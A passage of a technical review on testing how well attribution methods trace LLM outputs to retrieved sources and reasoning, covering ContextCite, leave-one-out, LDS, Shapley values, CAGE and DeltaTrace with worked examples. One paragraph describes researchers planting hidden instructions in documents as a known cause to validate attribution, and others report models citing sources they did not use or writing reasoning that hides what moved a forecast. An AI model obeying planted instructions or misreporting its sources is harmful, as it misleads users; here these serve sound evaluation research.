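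Huang and Chan reply that their measures do not simply reward dense scores, since random scores are the densest and perform poorly. Their sufficiency results on the 70-billion-parameter model support this, but their comprehensiveness results do not. The problem also arises outside soft erasure. Basu and Chakraborty used tests that delete or replace whole tokens, and found that explanations did worse than random selections in a third of the configurations they tried. Testers should always report the result for random scores, at the same share of words, next to each method's result.

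### Long responses sampled at every fifth token

A token-level method produces a separate set of scores for each token of a response. To reduce computation, Zhao and Shan test only every fifth token of a generated response and average the results. Huang and Chan do the same.

Sampling positions is reasonable for comparing methods over a whole dataset. A 200-token response has 40 sampled positions. If Soft-NS varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the tokens are independent, the average for one response has a standard error of about 0.05. Averaging over 200 such responses reduces this to about 0.003.

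The average is much less informative about what a reader wants to know. If the response contains one important figure that takes up a single token, the test has an 80% chance of skipping it. If the test includes the figure, it counts for one fortieth of the result. Most of the other positions contain articles, prepositions and word endings, which the model can often predict from the few words before them. A method could get a good average by tracing this local grammar correctly, even if it always fails to find the passage that supplied the figure.

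A fixed interval can also line up with the format of the response. In a list where every line has ten tokens, the test samples the same two places in each line, so it might always sample the punctuation and never the numbers. Starting at a random position in each response gives every token the same overall chance of being sampled. For a question about one claim, the tester should score every token in that claim and no others.

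The averaged result also does not test a combined explanation. A user who asks why the model wrote a paragraph usually wants one set of highlights rather than one for each token. If the software produces that set by adding up the scores for all the tokens, the total can be misleading even when each token's scores are good. For example, the many tokens that depend on the instructions can outweigh the few that depend on the evidence. To test the combined scores, the tester has to erase text according to them and measure the effect on the whole paragraph.

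## Tests that remove passages from a retrieved context

Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents often cite documents for each answer, so their users care more about sentences and passages than about single tokens. Removing a whole passage also leaves the others readable, unlike the scattered masks of soft erasure. A cited passage may support an answer without having caused the model to give it.

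### Causing a statement and supporting it

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which looks for the text that caused an output, from corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports it. In one of their tests, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to summarize a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York. They had planted an attack in the article, but the model refused even without it. Their method traced the refusal mainly to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. That sentence seems to have caused the refusal without logically supporting it.

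Citations often have the opposite problem, because a model that already knows an answer can write it from memory and then cite whichever passage fits, as *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes. The citation is then correct even though the model never used the passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) therefore calls a citation faithful only if it is correct and the model relied causally on the cited document. Jain and Vedam (2026) report in *CUE-R* that the same paper found up to 57% of citations to be unfaithful.

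Erasure measures whether a passage affected the model's output, so a passage may support a statement well even if removing it changes nothing. Checking for support requires a person or an entailment model to compare the passage with the statement. Erasure can help a developer find out why the system made a mistake, but a reader who wants to verify a claim needs supporting passages.

### Leave-one-out score, top-k drop and LDS

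Suppose the context has $d$ sources. An ablation is a list $v$ of $d$ ones and zeros, with 1 for each source that the tester keeps and 0 for each one removed. Let $f(v)$ be the probability of the original statement under forced scoring with the remaining sources, and $L(v)$ its logarithm. The leave-one-out score of source $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}_i = L(\text{all}) - L(\text{all except } i)$$

This is an attribution score like any other. The next two measures grade the scores $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_d$ of any attribution method. The top-k drop removes the set $T_k$ of the $k$ highest-scoring sources together:

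$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = L(\text{all}) - L(\text{all except } T_k)$$

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, uses $m$ random ablations $v_1, \dots, v_m$. For each one, the tester adds up the scores of the sources that remain and compares the sums with the measured probabilities:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(v_j)\big\},\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_{ji}\big\}\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the two lists put the ablations in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

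Suppose a method gives sources A, B and C scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, and the tester runs four ablations:

| Sources kept | Probability of the response | Rank | Sum of scores | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.08 | 3 | 1.0 | 4 |
| B and C | 0.05 | 4 | 1.2 | 3 |

Each pair of ranks differs by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4 and

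$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{4 \times (4^2 - 1)} = 0.6$$

The score of C is wrong, because C makes the response less likely both times it is present. If C had a score of −0.2, the LDS would be 1. The top-1 drop would not change, because that test removes A in either case. The LDS is therefore more thorough, but it depends only on the order of the sums, so multiplying every score by ten would not change it. Four ablations are also far too few for a real test. Of the 24 possible orders, 5 give an LDS of at least 0.6, so a random ranking would do this well about one time in five.

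### How ContextCite computes its scores

ContextCite starts by drawing random ablations, each of which keeps every source with a probability of one half. It deletes the excluded sources, runs forced scoring on the original statement and converts the probability to a logit, $y_j$. After $n$ such runs, it looks for weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(y_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

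and uses the weights as attribution scores. The first part is ordinary least squares. The penalty, with $\lambda = 0.01$, makes every nonzero weight costly, so the fit sets a weight to exactly zero unless the source clearly improves the prediction. Statisticians call this method LASSO.

The penalty makes it possible to score 98 sentences with 32 runs. Without it, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the 32 measurements perfectly. The penalty favors explanations that involve few sources, which is reasonable if few sources matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a statistical result that the number of runs needed grows with $k \log d$ when $k$ of the $d$ sources matter. For a fixed $k$, going from 100 sources to 1,000 therefore takes about 50% more runs.

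ContextCite weights all ablations equally, whereas LIME gives more weight to those that remove little text. With 98 sources, a typical ablation keeps between 44 and 54 of them, so nearly all of ContextCite's data come from contexts with about half their sources removed. The weight it assigns to a source is that source's average effect in such contexts, which may differ from its effect in the full context.

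### The 2024 evaluation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Both models are now old. They used up to 1,000 random examples from each of three datasets, with sentences as sources:

| Dataset | Task | Average number of sources | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that require several documents | 42 | 94 |
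| TyDi QA | Questions about one Wikipedia article | 166 | 872 |
| CNN DailyMail | Summaries of news articles | 32 | 172 |

The ContextCite experiments scored each sentence of a response separately and averaged the results. They ran ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations and compared it with leave-one-out scores, attention weights averaged over all heads and layers, gradients, and the similarity in meaning between source and statement.

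With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all the other methods on the top-k drop for k = 1, 3 and 5 and on the LDS. More ablations could improve the results. The drops were modest, perhaps because the models knew some of the facts or the articles stated them more than once. On the published charts, the largest drops are roughly between 0.6 and 1.8, depending on the model and dataset. A drop of 0.8 leaves a statement 45% as likely as before.

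Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly on Phi-3-mini, so good results on one model don't show that attention scores are reliable on another. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B, with 32 ablations and two datasets, again favored ContextCite.

### Keeping only the highest-scoring sources

In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept the top-scoring sources, deleted the rest and had Llama-3-8B answer the question again. This resembles a sufficiency test, except that they compared the new answer with the correct one rather than the model's original response. The table shows how much F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, changed from its value with the full context.

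| Top-scoring sentences selected | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3% | |
| 2 | +2.7% | |
| 4 | +3.1% | −0.4% |
| 8 | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 16 | 0.0% | +1.2% |
| 32 | | +1.3% |
| 64 | | +0.6% |
| 128 | | −0.1% |

Natural Questions consists of Google searches, each paired with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer. For HotpotQA, the experiment kept the whole document around each selected sentence, so the first row corresponds to a single document. HotpotQA questions require more than one document, so it makes sense that one was not enough.

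The gains are small, but the model answered at least as well from four sentences, or the documents around them, as from a context that averages 42 sentences. The sources were therefore sufficient for an answer of the same quality, but it is less clear whether they were sufficient for the same answer. If the original answer was wrong, a model given perfectly faithful sources should repeat the mistake, and a strict sufficiency test would count a corrected answer as a failure. Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to cases where the model found the right sources but misinterpreted them because of distracting text elsewhere in the context.

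### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose that passages A and B both give the date a bridge opened. The response log-probability is −0.1 if the context contains at least one of them and −4.6 if it contains neither. Removing either passage alone changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out score of zero. Removing both lowers the log-probability by 4.5.

A linear fit without a penalty handles this better. Over random ablations, the weight of A is the average log-probability with A minus the average without it. The log-probability is always −0.1 with A, but without A it is −0.1 half the time and −4.6 the other half, averaging −2.35. A therefore gets a weight of 2.25, and so does B. The weights add up to 4.5, the correct drop for removing both, but they predict a drop of 2.25 for removing just one, when the real drop is zero.

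Adding another passage, C, can show which tests detect the failure of leave-one-out. C is unrelated to the date, and removing it always lowers the score by 0.05. Leave-one-out ranks C first, while the linear fit ranks A and B first.

| Test | Leave-one-out | Linear fit | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 drop | 0.05 | 0 | larger |
| Top-2 drop | 0.05 | 4.50 | larger |
| Fall when only the top source is kept | 4.50 | 0.05 | smaller |
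| LDS over all eight combinations | 0.57 | 0.81 | larger |

The top-1 drop is misleading here because it is larger for leave-one-out, which ranks an almost irrelevant passage first. The top-2 drop and the retention test both show clearly that the linear fit is better. The LDS is also higher for the linear fit, but leave-one-out's 0.57 is too high for scores that missed the only large effect. Because the LDS uses ranks, getting the tiny effect of C right puts many of the combinations in the correct order. An ordinary correlation with the log-probabilities would be 0.01 for leave-one-out and 0.82 for the linear fit.

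The top-k drop works only if $k$ is at least as large as the number of copies. More copies also weaken the linear fit. The weight of a copy depends on how often a random ablation happens to remove all the others, so with $m$ copies each one gets

$$w = \frac{4.5}{2^{\,m-1}}$$

With five copies, the weight is 0.28. On average, only one ablation in 32 removes all five, so there is a 36% chance that the response never becomes unlikely in 32 ContextCite runs. With eight copies, the weight is 0.035, and a penalty of 0.01 would reduce it to zero even with unlimited runs.

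The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, avoids this. It credits each source with the average change in score when that source is added, taken over every order in which the sources can be added one at a time. With $m$ copies, each gets $4.5/m$, so the total is always 4.5. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar example in which three AI agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives every agent zero, while the Shapley value gives each a third of the points. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) finds that leave-one-out is faster for choosing which sentences to keep but less robust when supporting sentences are duplicated.

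Shapley estimates are not always better in practice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by weighting the ablations unequally. The sources it identified were less influential than those ContextCite identified, especially with few runs.

### Passages that need each other

Now suppose that A and B each contain half of the answer, so the log-probability is −0.1 with both and −4.6 otherwise.

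| | Two copies of the fact | Two halves of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 4.50 |
| Drop when both are removed | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Linear weight of each | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The linear weights are identical, so a user who sees two scores of 2.25 can't tell whether the passages repeat or complete each other. The user can find out with three extra runs, one without A, one without B and one without both. Checking every pair among the top five sources takes only ten joint removals in addition to the five single ones.

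Jain and Vedam ran this kind of test on Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2, using questions meant to need two passages. For each question, they retrieved five passages and had the model write a new answer after each change. Removing both supporting passages harmed the answers far more than removing either one. If the questions strictly required both passages, removing one would have ruined the answer, and removing the other would have done little further harm. The result suggests that the models could often answer with only one of the two, either by guessing or from memory.

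Adding a second copy of a passage often left the answer unchanged but still had some effect on the models' behavior, including how far their stated confidence was from what was justified.

### How often documents repeat themselves

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured repetition in long PDF documents such as financial reports and research papers. Of 154 test questions, 19.5% depended on a fact that the document also stated outside the marked evidence, typically in a sentence that restates a chart. In a second benchmark, which supplies retrieved passages and images, 28% of questions had an unmarked item that gave a required fact by itself. An AI model did the original annotation. Two people who reviewed a sample mostly found copies it had missed, so the true rates are probably higher.

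They then covered the evidence with gray boxes, or replaced it with a placeholder when testing the text-only model, and checked whether previously correct answers stayed correct. Every context contained at least one copy of the evidence.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with the marked location covered | Still correct with all known copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
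| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Across the four models, 41 to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when one location was removed but not when all of them were. In these cases, a leave-one-out test would have classified the marked location as unnecessary, although the answer depended on the fact it contained. The samples are small, and the researchers selected them to contain copies, so these figures do not give the error rate for ordinary documents. Covering random lines of the same area changed at most about 10% of answers.

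The same study ran ContextCite on the text-only model with 128 ablations. When a fact had no copy, the best-ranked block of marked text had an average rank of 2.7. When the fact had a copy, the average rank was 13, and the marked block got about a third of the usual score. The scores of all the copies together were about equal to the score of a single block when the fact appears only once. This roughly matches the formula above, which gives each source half of the full effect with two copies and a quarter with three.

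The remedy is to find the copies first and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model look for passages that state the same fact, then covered all the passages it found. This had 78% of the additional effect of covering every annotated copy. Covering every block that contained the same number or phrase worked at least as well but hid three times as much of the page, because a figure such as "41%" often appears with an unrelated meaning.

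If passages A and B state the same fact, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged and removing both changes it, whichever passage the model used. A removal test can therefore show that the answer depends on the fact, but not which passage the model took it from, even when every copy has been identified.

### Grading ablation methods by ablation

No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 test, because the test measures the drop from removing one source, and the leave-one-out score is that drop. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this by calling leave-one-out an oracle for k = 1. ContextCite has a similar advantage on the LDS, since it fits its weights to the results of random ablations and the LDS checks how well those weights predict such results. Attention and gradient scores are not fitted to ablations. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also learns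 from ablations and is also evaluated by top-k drop and LDS.

The usual reply is that the test defines importance. AT2's developers say that tokens influence a model if removing them would substantially affect what it generates. On this definition, a method that measures the effects of removals measures the right thing, and attention does badly because it predicts those effects poorly. A high LDS is also not guaranteed. A context with 98 sentences has about $3 \times 10^{29}$ possible ablations, and ContextCite predicts their effects from only 32. A linear model would fail if the sources interacted strongly.

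I find this reply convincing, but it doesn't show that the effect of removal is what users want to know. Someone who asks where a date came from won't be satisfied with a score of zero for both passages that contain it.

The reply also leaves open whether the method and the test share the same errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "He" refers to John. Suppose the model is asked where John spends his time and answers "Boston". Deleting the sentence about Charlie could make this answer less likely, so the sentence would get a positive score even though it contains nothing about John. The top-k drop would confirm the score because it is measured by making the same deletion.

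It is therefore useful to have evidence from outside the ablation framework, and one way to get it is to plant a cause. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents and kept the cases in which the model obeyed them. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and in 90% of a small set of handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini. These cases are easy because a successful attack is a single cause with a large effect, but the right answer is known without an ablation.

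A test can also edit a fact instead of removing it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaces a value with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, including their titles, and checks whether the model's new answer contains the false value. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* suggests adding irrelevant documents, which should not affect the attribution as long as the answer stays the same.

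### Training and testing a model's own citations

Many systems have the model write its own citations, and a removal test can grade these too. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use such a test to improve them. For a statement $r$ with cited sentences $E$ from context $C$, they define

$$\text{Prob-Drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{Prob-Hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

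Prob-Drop is comprehensiveness on a log scale, and Prob-Hold is sufficiency with the sign reversed, so higher is better for both. In their sum, the full-context term cancels:

$$\text{Reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The two passages with the same date show why both parts are necessary. Ignoring the small effect of C, the results are:

| Citation | Prob-Drop | Prob-Hold | Reward |
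|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passage C | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

When the context contains two copies of a supporting passage, Prob-Drop can't distinguish citing one copy from citing an irrelevant passage, because the other copy remains. Prob-Hold separates those two cases but not citing one copy from citing both. The combined reward ranks all three, but it favors citing every copy, and a reader may need only one.

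Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that others had trained to cite sentences. For each statement, they sampled ten candidate citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They used GPT-4o to check whether the cited sentences supported the statements. Across five datasets, citation F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer the selected citations, then selecting again, raised it to 79.1.

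On HotpotQA, they compared different ways of choosing among the same candidates:

| Choice of citation | F1 | Precision | Average length in tokens, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 64.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| The longest | 65.1 | 73.6 | 139.8 |
| Highest Prob-Drop | 66.6 | 78.1 | 92.9 |
| Highest Prob-Hold | 67.0 | 78.1 | 93.4 |
| Highest reward | 68.8 | 81.0 | 93.4 |

Longer citations tend to do well on a removal test because removing more text usually does more damage. The selected citations were only slightly longer than the originals, but training on them amplified the difference. Citations grew to 153 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below its value before training. When Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs, so that length no longer predicted which citation was better, F1 rose to 71.5.

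This experiment isn't circular, because GPT-4o judged support while the reward measures causes. It indicates that the sentences that cause a statement often support it. ContextCite's results also suggest this. With 256 ablations and no training in citation, it reached an F1 of 68.9, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o prompted to write citations. But a higher support score doesn't prove that the trained model's citations are more faithful.

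Other studies have removed documents to check whether the ones a model cites are the ones that affect its output. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that the dataset marks as evidence. Removing the ten retrieved documents one at a time showed that one of the cited documents had little influence, but removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the citations. This is a single case, and the shorter context, rather than the missing content, may have caused some of those changes.

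*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies leave-one-out on a larger scale, to a model that estimates the probability of future events from news articles and writes out its reasoning. Over 1,303 removals, the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.215. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance, so a reader of the reasoning would not have known that the article mattered.

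### The size of a source

These results depend on what counts as one source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried using single words as sources on DROP, a dataset of questions that often require counting or arithmetic. ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower than with sentences. They suggest that a linear model fits less well because a statement may depend on many words at once and words depend on each other more than sentences do.

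Sentences have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, cite the chunks by number. They compared only statements with similar amounts of cited text. Citation quality was usually best with chunks of four to eight sentences. At the best chunk size, the citation score was 2 to 97% higher (median 40%) than with single sentences, or than with pairs where the cited text was longer. In one example, the model cited the sentence that named a person but not the separate sentence that described his family relationship.

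This study is only indirect evidence about erasure, because an AI judge scored whether the citations supported the statements and nobody removed any text. The precision score favors large chunks, since a chunk counts as correct if any part of it is relevant. Still, if a single sentence often isn't enough to support a claim, it is also a poor unit for a retention test. A tester who keeps only "He married her in 1951" will find it insufficient, even if the model took the date from it.

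Paragraphs keep such sentences together, and removing a paragraph also removes any repetition inside it. But a high score for a paragraph doesn't identify the sentence responsible, and deleting a longer block shifts the remaining text further. Top-k drops are comparable only between tests that use the same units, because removing three paragraphs removes far more text than removing three sentences. Tests also need a rule for when to remove document titles. In the HotpotQA experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept a document's title as long as any of its sentences remained, so a name in the title could remain after the sentence that introduced it was removed.

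For most retrieved contexts, a tester can start with paragraphs, check the highest-scoring ones for copies elsewhere, and then score the sentences within them.

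## Tests on answers that build on the model's own earlier text

A duplicate passage in the context can hide the influence of the passage a tester removes. Text the model has already generated in its response can also hide it, as in the earlier example of the bridge's age.

Suppose a model reads several passages about a treaty and answers: "The treaty was signed in 1848. It was therefore in force by 1850." The tester removes the passage with the date and runs forced scoring. The probability of the second sentence falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, a log drop of 0.03, because the first sentence still gives the year.

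### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a source on part of a response is the fall in that part's log-probability when the tester removes the source and holds the earlier response text fixed. The total effect is the fall when the model may also write the earlier text differently. With $u$ for the original earlier text and $y$ for the sentence of interest,

$$\text{direct} = \log p(y \mid C, Q, u) - \log p(y \mid C', Q, u)$$

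$$\text{total} = \log \sum_{s} p(s \mid C, Q)\, p(y \mid C, Q, s) - \log \sum_{s} p(s \mid C', Q)\, p(y \mid C', Q, s)$$

where $s$ runs over everything the model could have written before $y$. For the treaty, invented numbers might be:

| | With the passage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence gives 1848 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| First sentence gives a year after 1850 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Second sentence, if the first gives 1848 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
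| Second sentence, if the first gives a later year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Second sentence, averaged over first sentences | 0.721 | 0.087 |

The direct effect is 0.03 and the total effect is 2.11.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaTrace* that even when the response's words are held fixed, the hidden representations of its tokens can change when the prompt changes. The direct effect therefore includes any influence that reaches the second sentence through the model's processing of "1848", but not any influence that works by changing the year.

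Forced scoring gives the direct effect in two runs without any sampling, but the result hides influence, as the example shows.

The total effect depends on every possible first sentence, which is too many to compute, so the tester samples some, places the original second sentence after each one and averages its probability. Sampling adds noise. With 100 samples from the shortened context, the standard error of the average probability, 0.087, is about 0.023, which makes the total effect uncertain by roughly ±0.27. With 20 samples, there is a 12% chance that none of the sampled first sentences gives 1848, in which case the estimated effect doubles to 4.28.

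Sampling also produces a new text that can differ from the original. If the model now begins with "The two governments met in the spring", then "It was therefore in force by 1850" is improbable simply because it doesn't follow from that opening. In a long answer, there may be no sensible place to insert the original sentence. The tester can instead compare whole responses by meaning, but this reintroduces the problems of entailment scores.

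Scoring the whole response avoids the choice. The first sentence's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.10 and the second's from 0.80 to 0.78, so the response log-probability drops by 2.22. Multiplying the two sentence probabilities gives the probability that the model would write exactly this response from the given context, so 2.22 is the total effect on this response. The distinction matters when the tester scores a single claim. A reasonable compromise is to include in the score the earlier sentences that the claim builds on.

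A tester can also treat the first sentence as one more copy of the fact and remove it together with the passage:

| Probability of the second sentence | First sentence kept | First sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Passage kept | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Passage removed | 0.78 | 0.02 |

With the first sentence deleted, removing the passage lowers the log-probability by 3.00. This takes only two more runs, but the result is not the total effect either, and the model would be unlikely to write a response that opens with "It was therefore".

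### How CAGE passes influence through the response

Walker and Ewetz propose a method, CAGE, to recover the hidden influence without sampling. It builds a graph from the output of any ordinary attribution method. For each generated sentence, the attribution method scores every prompt sentence and every earlier generated sentence. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1.

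Let $A$ be the matrix of these influences, with one row for each sentence and zeros in the rows of the prompt sentences. CAGE computes

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

The first term contains direct influence, the second contains influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, and so on. To explain several sentences, CAGE adds up their rows of $Y$ and reports only the columns for the prompt. (Walker and Ewetz also print a formula for a single row, but taken literally it stops after the second term.)

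For the treaty, suppose one passage gives the date and another describes how treaties were ratified:

| Influence on | Date passage | Ratification passage | First sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Second sentence, direct | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Second sentence, through the first | 0.63 | 0.07 | |
| Second sentence, total in CAGE | 0.68 | 0.32 | |

The usual approach, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, discards the influence of generated text and reports the 0.05 and 0.25. It ranks the ratification passage first, whereas CAGE ranks the date passage first.

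The multiplication assumes that a sentence passes on influence from its sources in the same proportions, whichever part of the sentence later text uses. Suppose the first sentence also named the city where the treaty was signed, and half of the influence on that sentence came from a third passage about the city. CAGE would assign 0.35 to that passage, although the city has nothing to do with whether the treaty was in force by 1850. A graph of single tokens could separate the city from the year, but the experiments use sentences.

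Because each row must add up to 1, CAGE also exaggerates the prompt's role in a sentence the model wrote mostly from memory, scaling up the prompt's small scores until they account for the whole sentence. It can't show that a passage made a sentence less likely.

Walker and Ewetz defend both restrictions with a test on 100 inputs. When they allowed negative values and skipped the scaling, influence could change sign from step to step and some values grew out of control. Skipping only the scaling made the explanations less faithful when the underlying scores came from replacing sentences. When the scores came from attention multiplied by integrated gradients, skipping the scaling slightly improved the result on one model and did not change it on a larger one.

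### The perturbation tests of CAGE

To test the scores, Walker and Ewetz replace prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence and leaving each replacement in place. After each step, they measure the probability of the original output. RISE is the area under the curve of these probabilities, and MAS adds a penalty when a sentence's score does not match the drop in probability from replacing it. Lower is better for both.

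The researchers used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, and 500 examples from each of three datasets. MorehopQA asks questions that combine several facts with a further step, such as counting the letters in a film director's first name. In Facts, the prompt contains nine claims from Wikipedia and asks for a list of three. The researchers, not the model, produced this list by choosing claims at random, and the method explains two of them. Math consists of word problems with added distractor sentences, and the method explains the final sentence of the model's solution.

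These are the RISE results for the larger Qwen model, with row attribution before the arrow and CAGE after it:

| Underlying scores | MorehopQA | Facts | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence replacement, log drop | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.207 → 0.159 | 0.195 → 0.154 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 → 0.233 | 0.209 → 0.160 | 0.202 → 0.149 |
| Sentence replacement, KL divergence | 0.249 → 0.236 | 0.185 → 0.184 | 0.161 → 0.158 |
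| Integrated gradients | 0.395 → 0.361 | 0.210 → 0.202 | 0.204 → 0.196 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.383 → 0.369 | 0.235 → 0.232 | 0.223 → 0.218 |

CAGE won all 120 comparisons across all models, datasets and both measures. The average improvement was 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math, with a maximum of 37%. In the table, the first two methods improve by 21 to 26% and the other three by 0.5 to 9%.

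The perfect record of 120 wins is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because RISE and MAS use the same curves, so their results are not independent, and some wins are tiny. On Facts, for example, the average score fell only from 0.185 to 0.184, and each average has a standard error of about 0.004. Both methods explained the same examples, so the difference may be more precise than those errors suggest, but Walker and Ewetz do not report its uncertainty. The underlying method often matters more than the graph. On Math with the larger Llama model, KL scores reached 0.238 without the graph, while integrated gradients reached only 0.412 with it (lower is better).

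The average gains of up to 40% reported in the abstract are for a different measure, attribution coverage, on which CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons on Math. Coverage is the fraction of relevant prompt sentences whose share of the total score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. If a problem has three relevant sentences and two distractors, an equal share is one third, so any share between 17% and 50% counts. A method that gave all five sentences 20% would get perfect coverage without distinguishing relevant sentences from distractors, while the highest average in the comparison was 0.635. Passing influence through many intermediate sentences tends to even out the scores, which may explain part of CAGE's gain.

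### What the perturbation test holds fixed

CAGE is meant to capture the prompt's total influence, so it matters whether the test measures a direct or a total effect. Walker and Ewetz say they measure the probability of the original output but do not specify what happens to the text generated before it. They use "output" for the sentences being explained, so they probably score those sentences and leave the earlier ones in place.

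On that reading, the test measures the direct effect. Removing the date passage would hardly change the probability of the second treaty sentence, so ranking that passage first would not improve CAGE's score. CAGE's wins would then need another explanation, possibly that the scores for a single sentence are noisy and combining them with the scores for earlier sentences averages out some of the noise.

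If Walker and Ewetz scored the whole response instead, the test would measure the total effect on that exact text. But this would put row attribution at a disadvantage, because its scores cover only the selected sentences. A fair comparison would sum row attribution's scores over all response sentences. In the treaty example, this sum is 0.95 for the date passage and 0.35 for the ratification passage, which ranks them correctly without a graph. They do not report this comparison.

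Liang and colleagues score a stored response that includes all of the model's reasoning, its answer and the end-of-sequence token. They hold this response fixed, so each token is scored after the same earlier response tokens. Their method, DeltaTrace, compares a run on the original prompt with one in which end-of-sequence tokens replace all the prompt tokens to be explained. It traces the difference in response log-probability back through the model's operations and divides it among those tokens. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured difference.

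They compared it with six other methods on Qwen3-8B, including FlashTrace, which follows influence recursively through generated tokens. These are some of the RISE results:

| | HotpotQA (48 examples) | MorehopQA (95) | MATH (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-replacement method | 0.133 | 0.249 | 0.380 |
| FlashTrace | 0.033 | 0.128 | 0.349 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.232 |

DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of 13 tasks, and FlashTrace had the lowest on the other three. DeltaTrace has no separate step for passing influence from one response sentence to the next, but it doesn't need one here because the target includes the sentences in which the model first used the evidence. DeltaTrace also has an advantage because the test tracks the same quantity that DeltaTrace divides among the tokens. The results therefore don't show which method would best explain a final answer if the target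 were that answer alone.

### Removing parts of the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write intermediate thoughts, often at length, before their final response. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues define thought attribution as finding the parts of this reasoning that influenced the response. They treat the question and the thoughts together as the input. The sources are individual sentences or tokens from the thoughts and from any passage supplied with the question.

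The experiment tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, using 400 examples each from DROP and Global Opinions QA. Each DROP question comes with a paragraph, while Global Opinions QA questions ask for opinions on world affairs and come with no text. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens, and the researchers excluded examples in which it was still reasoning at that limit. They removed sources by blocking attention in every layer and scored each sentence of the final response separately, using the top-5 drop and the LDS.

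The paper's method, AT2, learns from ablations how much weight to give each attention head. It consistently beat gradients and plain average attention, and performed about as well as linear surrogate models fitted to many ablations of the individual example. The paper presents the scores in charts, without a table of values.

These tests target one sentence of the response and treat everything before it, including the model's thoughts, as input. When the tester removes a thought, the rest stay exactly as the model wrote them, even those it would never have written without the removed thought. The scores therefore measure only direct effects on the final response. They can show which thoughts the model used when it wrote the answer, but not which ones led it to that conclusion.

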